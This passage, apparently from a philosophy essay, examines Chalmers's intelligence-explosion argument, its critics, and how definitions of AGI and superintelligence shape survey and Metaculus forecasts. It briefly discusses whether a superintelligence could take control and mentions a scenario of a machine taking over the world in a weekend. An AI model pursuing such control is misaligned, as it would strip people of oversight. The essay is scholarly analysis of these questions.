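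Suppose, using invented figures, that the first designers have an ability of 100 and each generation of machines designs the next. In one scenario, each generation is 10% better than the one before. In a second, the gains halve each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. In a third, they shrink more slowly, to 10% divided by the generation number.

| Generation | Gains of 10% | Gains that halve | Gains of 10% ÷ generation |
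|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

The first series passes a hundred times the starting ability in the 49th generation. The second never gets past about 121.4. The third has no upper limit, but it takes about 6 × 10^19 generations to reach a hundred times the starting ability. Shrinking gains can therefore keep ability below a fixed limit or only make higher levels take very long to reach.

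Where a series of gains levels off also matters. If the first gain is 100% and each later gain is half the one before, ability levels off at about 4.8 times its starting value. That might be enough for superintelligence, depending on what the units measure.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller steps can approach a limit, as they do in the second series. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, since every step has to be at least δ. That is correct, but the doubt then applies to the claim that each machine could manage a step of that size. Chalmers concedes he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and he suspects his case depends largely on the proportionality thesis.

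He offers little evidence for that thesis. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also denies that the difference was small. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so a more intelligent person is not always a better designer.

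A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a good test of the reasoning. A superteacher is someone whom we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Machine designers can change the machine that does the learning, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their students have. This is a reason to expect more steps of improvement from machines than from teachers, but we can't infer from it how many.

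Improving a design in small steps could also stall at one that no small change improves, even though better designs exist. Chalmers answers that a mind can be improved in a great many ways, so all of them are less likely to stall at once, and that a designer who sees a much better design can move straight to it.

If repeated design stalls early, speed and numbers might make up for it. Chalmers asks McDermott, who accepted that AI+ is possible, to imagine a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Chalmers thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Its factories and experiments wouldn't speed up with its thinking, but it would be far ahead of everyone at purely intellectual work. Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, but the thesis doesn't depend entirely on it.

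### Doing without "intelligence"

Pigliucci's main complaint about Chalmers's talk was that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++, and relied instead on "an unspecified quantity 'G'". He also thought Chalmers had inferred growth in intelligence from growth in computing power, though the two are different. In his paper, Chalmers defines the three terms and says that hardware trends are a poor guide, because finding the right software is the harder problem. But his definitions assume that some measure of intelligence applies to people and machines alike, which Prinz and others doubt.

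Chalmers then restates the argument without the assumption, using two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying: systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. Programming ability is a plausible G. If people can create machines that program better than people do, and those machines can create better ones, then programming ability will rise far above the human level unless something prevents it, and H will rise with it.

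This is a good answer to the complaint that nothing follows until someone defines intelligence, because we can compare two programmers without a theory of the mind. It also avoids most of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objections to ranking minds on one scale, since each ability has its own scale.

However, it makes the conclusion narrower. Superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so G has to be linked to each of a great many Hs. Chalmers calls the strength of these links an open question. He adds that G need only go along with the ability to create systems that have H. For instance, a machine that was a brilliant designer might be good at designing happy or persuasive machines without being happy or persuasive itself.

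That helps, but a designer also needs a way to tell whether a new design is better than the old one. Two chess programs can play each other a million times overnight, but finding out which of two programs teaches children to read better requires several months of testing with children. This would slow progress in teaching without preventing it. Poetry may be a harder case, because human judges might be unable to recognise an improvement at all. So Chalmers's answer works well for programming and mathematics, fairly well for skills with slow but clear tests, and worst where success is a matter of taste.

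Part of Pigliucci's complaint applies again to the word "proportionate". Four systems that score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seem to show an explosion, but on a logarithmic scale they score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Chalmers acknowledges this and asks for a measure that matches our ordinary sense of how much better one system is than another. People may not agree on such a measure, but they could still agree that the fourth system programs better than anyone alive. The thesis needs comparisons of that kind, along with some threshold for "greatly" in each domain.

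### The intelligence explosion as a claim about speed

An intelligence explosion has to be rapid, but the table of generations above doesn't include how long each generation lasts. At 10% improvement per generation, reaching a hundred times the starting ability takes 49 generations. That is less than a year if each generation lasts a week, and 980 years if each lasts twenty years. Most people would call the first case an explosion and nobody would call the second one that, even though the final machines are equally capable.

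Chalmers also distinguishes a speed explosion, in which machines become faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent. Suppose machines do the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the process before the speed became infinite.

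Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require very fast growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold increase in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

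Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated growth of that kind before. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the accelerating growth of world population would make it infinite by 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis. He says they don't show that it is physically impossible, and most of them concern only speed.

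| Thorstad's reason | His example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Growth must continue until machines exceed people as people exceed mice | Speed, and to some extent the size of the final gap |
| Good ideas become harder to find | New US drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s | Speed, unless the ideas run out |
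| One bottleneck can hold up everything | If a tenth of a process can't go faster, the whole can go at most ten times faster | Speed |
| Resources and physical laws | The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across | Speed, and possibility if the limit lies near human level |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction | Speed, unless computing power stops growing |

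The last reason depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, where each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad's point about transistors is stronger. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be absurd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

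His argument about ideas is the most important for speed, and it also undermines Bostrom's model. An earlier working paper under the same title, Thorstad (2022), examines that model in detail. Bostrom divides the design effort that goes into a system by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort a given improvement takes:

rate of improvement = design effort / recalcitrance

If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster-than-exponential growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with the history of computing, in which capacity kept doubling with what he takes to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold.

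This is strong evidence against Bostrom's assumption but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find, provided that the capacity to do research grows faster than the difficulty. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each needed only about 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling also let machines do 15% more research, the pace would hold without any extra people. If it let them do twice as much, each doubling would take a little more than half as long as the last. These estimates cover only research, and new factories and power stations might still take years to build.

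*Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, replies to Thorstad and other recent critics. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. It also uses evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model to argue that strong growth is plausible. The abstract for the AI & Humanity Lab talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

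The evidence for strong growth is uncertain. Models of this type often depend on a number, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. With fully automated research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. After Davidson's co-author posted the draft on a forum, a commenter pointed out that one of its 90% confidence ranges for r should have run from 0.82 to 2.42. Most of that range is above 1, but it also includes values below 1.

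The same commenter also doubted that doubling the number of AI researchers would double the research. The co-author asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer, instead of hiring more people. The average new hire would fall further and further below Ava's ability, while the copies would be just as good as her and could retrain in other subjects. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. He may well be right about that, but a company that could train one such system could probably train several hundred different ones, though doing so would take some extra time.

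## How a forecast depends on the definition behind it

Two people who agree on how fast AI research will speed up may still give different dates for superintelligence because they define it differently. One might count a machine as superintelligent when it outperforms every individual expert, and the other only when it outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together.

### A probability for every date

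A full forecast gives, for each date, the probability that some machine has met a stated condition by then. If C is the condition and t the date:

F_C(t) = P(some machine has met C by t)

F_C can rise or stay level over time but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The single year in a headline is usually the median, the year F_C reaches 50%.

Suppose that condition S is stricter than condition L, meaning that any machine that meets S also meets L. Every future in which a machine meets S by 2040 is then also a future in which one meets L by 2040, so for anyone with consistent beliefs:

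F_S(t) ≤ F_L(t), for every t

The curve for the stricter condition, S, never lies above the curve for L, and its median is never earlier. The two curves can be almost identical, for example if the forecaster expects a machine that meets L to produce one that meets S within a week. If a machine could meet either condition without meeting the other, the curves may cross.

Each curve levels off at the probability that a machine ever meets the condition. If that probability is 40%, the curve never reaches 50%, so a forecaster asked for a median year must answer "never". A curve can even stay at zero for something possible. People could build a full-size copy of Paris out of matchsticks, for example, but nobody ever will. Likewise, someone certain that a worldwide ban will hold forever can give superintelligence zero probability of arriving by any date and still accept the thesis.

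The gap between forecasts based on a strict and a loose definition of superintelligence depends partly on the pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms, then round down. Nobody knows how much computing power either definition would require, but if the strict one needed 100 times as much effective compute as the loose one, it would be met two years later at that pace. If growth slowed to threefold a year, it would be met just over four years later. The same difference in definition therefore adds more years to a forecast that assumes slow progress, so a precise definition matters less to people who expect very fast progress.

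### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have very good records of prediction. In June 2026 it published results from April and May in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

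Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They also said when they would expect this if it happened. The median expert gave 80% for the first question and 2050 for the second. It is easy to remember this as "a 50% chance by 2050", but the second answer assumes that agreement comes before 2100. For one forecaster who held both views, the chance by 2050 would be:

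0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%

The experts' other figures convert in the same way:

| By | If agreement comes before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Without the assumption, this forecaster would reach 50% in about 2057 if the probability rose steadily between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

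The multiplication is only an illustration, because the published figures are medians across a panel, and multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, 30% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, given that it comes before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the survey, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's two figures gives chances of agreement by 2050 of 16%, 15% and 81%, with a median of 16%. This difference could matter because the panellists disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty for the other half.

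The definition's limit on cost can delay the date of AGI even if ability doesn't. Imagine a system that meets every other part of the definition but costs 80 times as much as human labour. If computing costs fell each year to a quarter of the previous year's level, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed workload, the system would take two years to reach the limit of five times the cost of human labour. During those two years, it could do the work but wouldn't count as AGI.

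A footnote in the same publication defines AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human, but drops the limit on cost. A very expensive system that outperforms the best humans could meet only the footnote's definition, while a cheap one at the 92nd percentile could meet only the main one. We therefore can't tell from the wording which definition should be met first.

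The question is also about what panellists will say. They might take years to agree that AGI exists after it has arrived, or they might agree too early. It is easy to confuse a forecast of their answers with a forecast of AGI itself. Someone who predicts that 30% of a panel will say AGI exists may be certain that those 30% will be wrong. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report and the post itself after critics pointed out a confusion of this kind.

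The same panel also forecast a much narrower milestone: when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Because the two questions set different milestones, the same experts' answers are twenty years apart, even though the later one assumes that the panel will agree on AGI this century.

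### Every task and every occupation

The clearest evidence that a question's wording changes the forecast dates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines "could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

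Most people would read these as nearly the same condition. If anything, the first is stricter. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, but some tasks may belong to no occupation. By the rule above, the date for high-level machine intelligence should be no earlier than the date for full automation. In the answers, it was decades earlier.

| Survey conducted in | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
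|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, whose 2,778 participants gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 but didn't give full automation a 10% chance until 2037. The group's fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers behind the survey say the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear, though differences in definition and in how they asked the questions may explain part of it.

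Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But chance differences between the two groups are a poor explanation for a gap this large that recurs across surveys.

One possible explanation is that people answering about full automation were thinking of adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question only says that machines "could be built", but respondents may have read it the same way. Another possible explanation is that "occupation" makes people think of the job that would be hardest to automate, perhaps a priest or a nursery teacher, while "every task" doesn't bring any particular job to mind. Either explanation would mean that small differences in wording changed what people imagined, even though the written conditions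 were nearly the same.

The fourth survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. These are reasons to doubt both dates, but they don't explain why the dates are so far apart, because the people who answered came from the same pool.

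The effect of wording is large even compared with the effect of real events. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved about 18 years earlier. In the 2024 survey alone, the two wordings produced dates about three times as far apart, 2042 and 2098. Quoting only 2042 as the date AI researchers expect leaves out this difference.

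In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski goes further and recommends combining the answers to both questions into one forecast. He thinks this would change the result a lot but is only moderately confident that it would improve it. Combining them makes sense if the two conditions really are the same, because the difference is then an error in how people answer, which averaging may reduce. But if some respondents were forecasting capability and others adoption, the combined curve would not be a forecast of either. He is much more confident that analysts should show the whole range of responses, which is hard to object to.

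### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to public questions, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI system. As of 26 July 2026, the community's forecasts were 23 August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general" system, from about 1,900.

To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation. It also has to resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the other question, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, answer exam questions from many subjects, solve hard programming problems and assemble a complicated model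 car from instructions.

The second set is harder overall, so we would expect its date to be later. But it doesn't include everything in the first set, because it doesn't require *Montezuma's Revenge*. The four years between the dates might mostly be the time needed to get a robot to build a model car, so we can't treat them as the time needed to make AI more general.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition of general AI may be too strict, because robotics lags behind and a system could do remote jobs or help with research without meeting the definition. It argues that the definition is also too loose, because it doesn't test whether a system can work towards a goal over a long period or have new scientific insights. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs.

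Because Metaculus's test for general AI includes a robotics requirement, superintelligence could arrive before any machine passes the test. A machine that greatly exceeded everyone at every kind of intellectual work but couldn't control a robot arm would fail the test. It would still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, at least if motor skill doesn't count as cognitive. So although people usually assume that AGI must come first, October 2032 is not the earliest possible date for superintelligence, even for someone who fully trusts the forecast.

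### From human level to superintelligence

An older survey separated the arrival of human-level AI from the step beyond it. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for dates for human-level machine intelligence, and then asked how likely superintelligence would be within two years and within thirty years after that. They published the results in 2014. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reprint the tables from Bostrom's book. The dates for human-level AI were:

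| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association, 2013 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors, 2013 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

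Respondents across all groups put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty. The most cited authors gave 5% and 50%. They also differed from the other respondents about when human-level AI would arrive. Asking only for the date of superintelligence would not have separated this disagreement from the one about how long the next step would take.

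The authors' median of 2050 for human-level AI and a median of thirty years from then to superintelligence don't imply a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2080, even for one person who held both views. Suppose the time between the two doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. There is then a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within thirty years, so the chance of superintelligence by 2080 is at least 25%. There is also a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050 and superintelligence takes more than thirty years to follow, so the chance is at most 75%. The two medians alone don't narrow this range further.

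In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander also separates two steps, but his second step is adoption. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than three years later, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. He expects a delay because companies have to release the technology, train it for particular uses and get past regulators. He notes that the personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. Someone who expected AGI in 2034 but widespread automation only in 2050 would disagree with Alexander only about how fast offices change, though the disagreement might seem broader.

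### Telling a difference in meaning from a difference about the world

The simplest way to find out whether two forecasters disagree about the world is to ask each of them to date the other's condition as well as their own. Suppose Ana says 2032 and Ben says 2050. Ana is thinking of AI that can do most remote jobs, and Ben of AI that beats the best human at every kind of intellectual work. Each then answers both questions (all the years are invented):

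| | Most remote jobs | Better than the best human at everything intellectual |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2032 | 2049 |
| Ben, in one case | 2033 | 2050 |
| Ben, in another case | 2044 | 2050 |

In the first case, they agree almost entirely but have been using a word differently. In the second, Ben thinks AI will take much longer to learn ordinary jobs but will improve quickly after that. This real disagreement would be easy to miss because they nearly agree about the harder condition.

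Agreement on a year can be just as misleading. Suppose Ana and Ben both say 2040, but Ana means AI that does most remote jobs and Ben means AI that is better than people at everything. Ben then expects much faster progress, because he must think AI will do most remote jobs by 2040 at the latest, and probably well before.

We can compare forecasts directly when they use the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used Metaculus's definition of general AI, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. The Metaculus community now gives a 50% chance by 2032. Since the definition is the same, the difference must come from the forecasters or the evidence they had. 80,000 Hours points to both, noting that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released and that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

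When people disagree about whether a kind of AI already exists, they often define it differently, because everyone can try the same systems. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The poll is small, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as "a wide range". Someone could accept that AGI exists in this sense and still agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert that a system good enough for every non-physical occupation is decades away.

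In the same poll, 5.9% thought that artificial superintelligence already existed. The poll defined this as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of fields. A system that meets this definition should also meet the one for AGI, and fewer people thought that superintelligence existed than thought AGI did, as the rule requires.

Murphy and colleagues report that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. Part of this gap is probably a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. But the panellists were answering questions with written conditions, and company leaders often don't give any. Until one of those leaders says what a machine would have to do, by when, and at what cost, nobody can work out how much of the gap comes from different definitions of superintelligence.

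## Why philosophers have argued about the thesis more than the date

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100. His argument doesn't depend on either estimate. He thought the exact length of "before long" didn't matter much, and chose centuries because that was cautious but still soon enough to interest readers.

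Philosophers who write about superintelligence often have opinions about when it might arrive, but few of their arguments depend on those opinions. There are exceptions, including some of the best-known philosophers in the field.

### Philosophers who do discuss timing

Bostrom has changed his approach to timing more than once. His 1998 paper argued for a date. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the book did not argue that a breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict one precisely. He thought one somewhat likely this century, discussed timing in the opening chapters and spent most of the book on what would happen afterwards. He begins the first chapter with humanity's past changes in growth rate, but says he doesn't put much weight on them. He thought surveys of AI experts gave too little chance to late dates. A comment in *Superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting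 AI* quotes his view that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, seems too low. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he returned to timing, but asked when people should launch a superintelligence, not when they will be able to.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have also written about the pace of AI. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 work by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for estimates that imply faster growth in effective compute than their own figure of tenfold a year. They cite a 2020 work by Ord among discussions of rapid takeoff. Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis are mostly about speed too. Anyone who knows how much more growth is needed can calculate a date from a growth rate.

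Genewein and colleagues set out to study progress beyond AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone", but they still discuss timing. They say that predictions of utopia or disaster depend on how capable machines will be and when, and they spend several pages on growth rates.

Chalmers's critics paid less attention to dates. Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries on his paper by main topic. About twelve were on whether there would be AI or an intelligence explosion at all. The others were on how to handle one, what it would be like, consciousness, personal identity and links to other fields. He had no category for when it would happen. (Only nine of the contributors were academic philosophers, so this tells us about the wider debate as well.)

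Even so, the timeframe of centuries mattered in Chalmers's exchange with Hanson. Hanson agreed that civilisation would have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but said that this follows from past trends, so Chalmers's analysis added little. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the "crucial temporal element". IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and at that rate would rise 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but it wouldn't put them as far above us as we are above mice. Hanson's objection would have been much harder to answer if Chalmers had allowed a million years.

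A timescale of centuries also allows for very different events. In the blog post *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson contrasts it with a scenario he had debated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement becomes able to take over the world in a weekend. Someone could accept everything Chalmers says about centuries and still find that scenario absurd.

### Questions that need no date

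Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half without knowing when, or whether, a proof would come. But they knew exactly what the hypothesis was, and they proved many results that hold if it is true. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses it as an example of a problem whose solution is hard to date because it depends on new ideas. People are better at predicting what the paper calls "grind", such as when a company will finish a video game, because that depends mostly on the amount of work. If superintelligence requires new ideas, its date will be hard to predict for the same reason, and harder still because nobody knows which ideas are missing.

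Philosophers can debate some questions about superintelligence without knowing when it will arrive, because the answers don't depend on the date. They can ask whether a detailed simulation of someone's brain would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. They can also ask whether a very intelligent machine could have any goal, or whether its intelligence would rule some out.

The question of whether superintelligence is possible also suits philosophical argument, because people can find a bad step in the reasoning without measuring anything or predicting the price of chips. Armstrong and Sotala take Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem as an example. They think it assumes that a real computer running a real program would behave more like an ideal system that knows everything provable than like a human being.

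Leaving out the date works less well for questions about power. Whether a superintelligence could take control depends partly on what else exists when it arrives, such as rival machines, well-defended networks or a treaty, and these change from decade to decade. A philosopher who leaves out the date therefore has to describe the world the machine arrives in, or give an answer for each of several worlds.

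A third reason to start with the thesis is that preparation may take a long time. If learning to control a superintelligence takes forty years and the machine is fifty years away, the work has to start within ten. Drew McDermott told Chalmers that people should talk about environmental catastrophe instead, and then nuclear war, while Daniel Dennett said they should talk about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

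This is a good answer because a hundred people is so few. But it includes "in the next century", so it relies on more than the undated thesis. If the 1% were spread over the next million years, the hundred people could reasonably wait.

### The record of dated predictions

Philosophers also have reason not to rely on predicted dates, because past ones have been unreliable. For Armstrong and Sotala's study, researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) collected 257 predictions about AI from literature going back to 1950, 95 of which were predictions of when AI would arrive.

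Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if they gave probabilities, and the median for a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, such as superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. There weren't many of these, but including them blurs the differences between definitions.

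He also had to interpret vague phrases. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that under his rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could yield dates fifty years apart, although people probably mean much the same by both.

Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common even among experts, which means that many of the predictions must be badly wrong, whatever the right date is. They also clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

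*Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Bostrom's suggestion about why people like to predict radical change in about twenty years. Twenty years is close enough to get attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Anything due within five or ten years would probably be in limited use already. Twenty years may also be about how long the forecaster has left before retirement, so being wrong would do them little harm. A related theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

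Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data didn't record whether someone was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert judgement without further reasons, and the pair had apparently read it as a list of experts. That column marked exactly 62 predictions. I. J. Good and several other people appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

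Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions do differ. AI Impacts also edited the data, removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adding missing ones, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives 2101 for people outside the field who weren't futurists. The groups contained between 6 and 16 people, so the exact years mean little.

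The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it. AI Impacts found a similar effect in public statements, which gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write articles about it.

The finding about timing held up better after the correction. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. If people always say AI is twenty years away, their answers contain almost no information about when it will arrive. But the similarity is only weak evidence of such a habit, because most of the predictions in the data were made within twenty years of one another.

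Individual forecasters can also change their minds quickly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The early figures are rough reconstructions, and not all of them refer to quite the same event. Still, a philosophy paper based on his 2018 date would have needed revising by early 2020.

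Nobody had built human-level AI in 2012, so the predictions in this record could have failed by then but not succeeded. The fifteen failures show that some people expected AI too early, but not how many of the other predictions would turn out to be too late. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) again rated expert judgement about timing as poor. Being less certain means giving more probability to early dates as well as late ones, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who hopes that superintelligence is far away.

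### When the "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that discussing remote technologies can do harm. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but its objection applies to superintelligence too. Nordmann objects to arguments that start with a possibility and make it seem inevitable. For example, a writer might start by saying that if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be like letting people die. By the end, the writer has dropped the "if" and treats anyone who doubts the research as an accomplice to murder.

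Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource, because a committee that spends time on immortality has less time for technologies that already affect people. He contrasts this with global warming, where politicians and the public asked whether the trend was real before they looked for remedies.

One of Nordmann's targets is Bostrom, who had written that anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this to mean that we must take seriously anything we can't be sure is impossible. He compares this reasoning to that of creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when they don't get it, ask for equal treatment.

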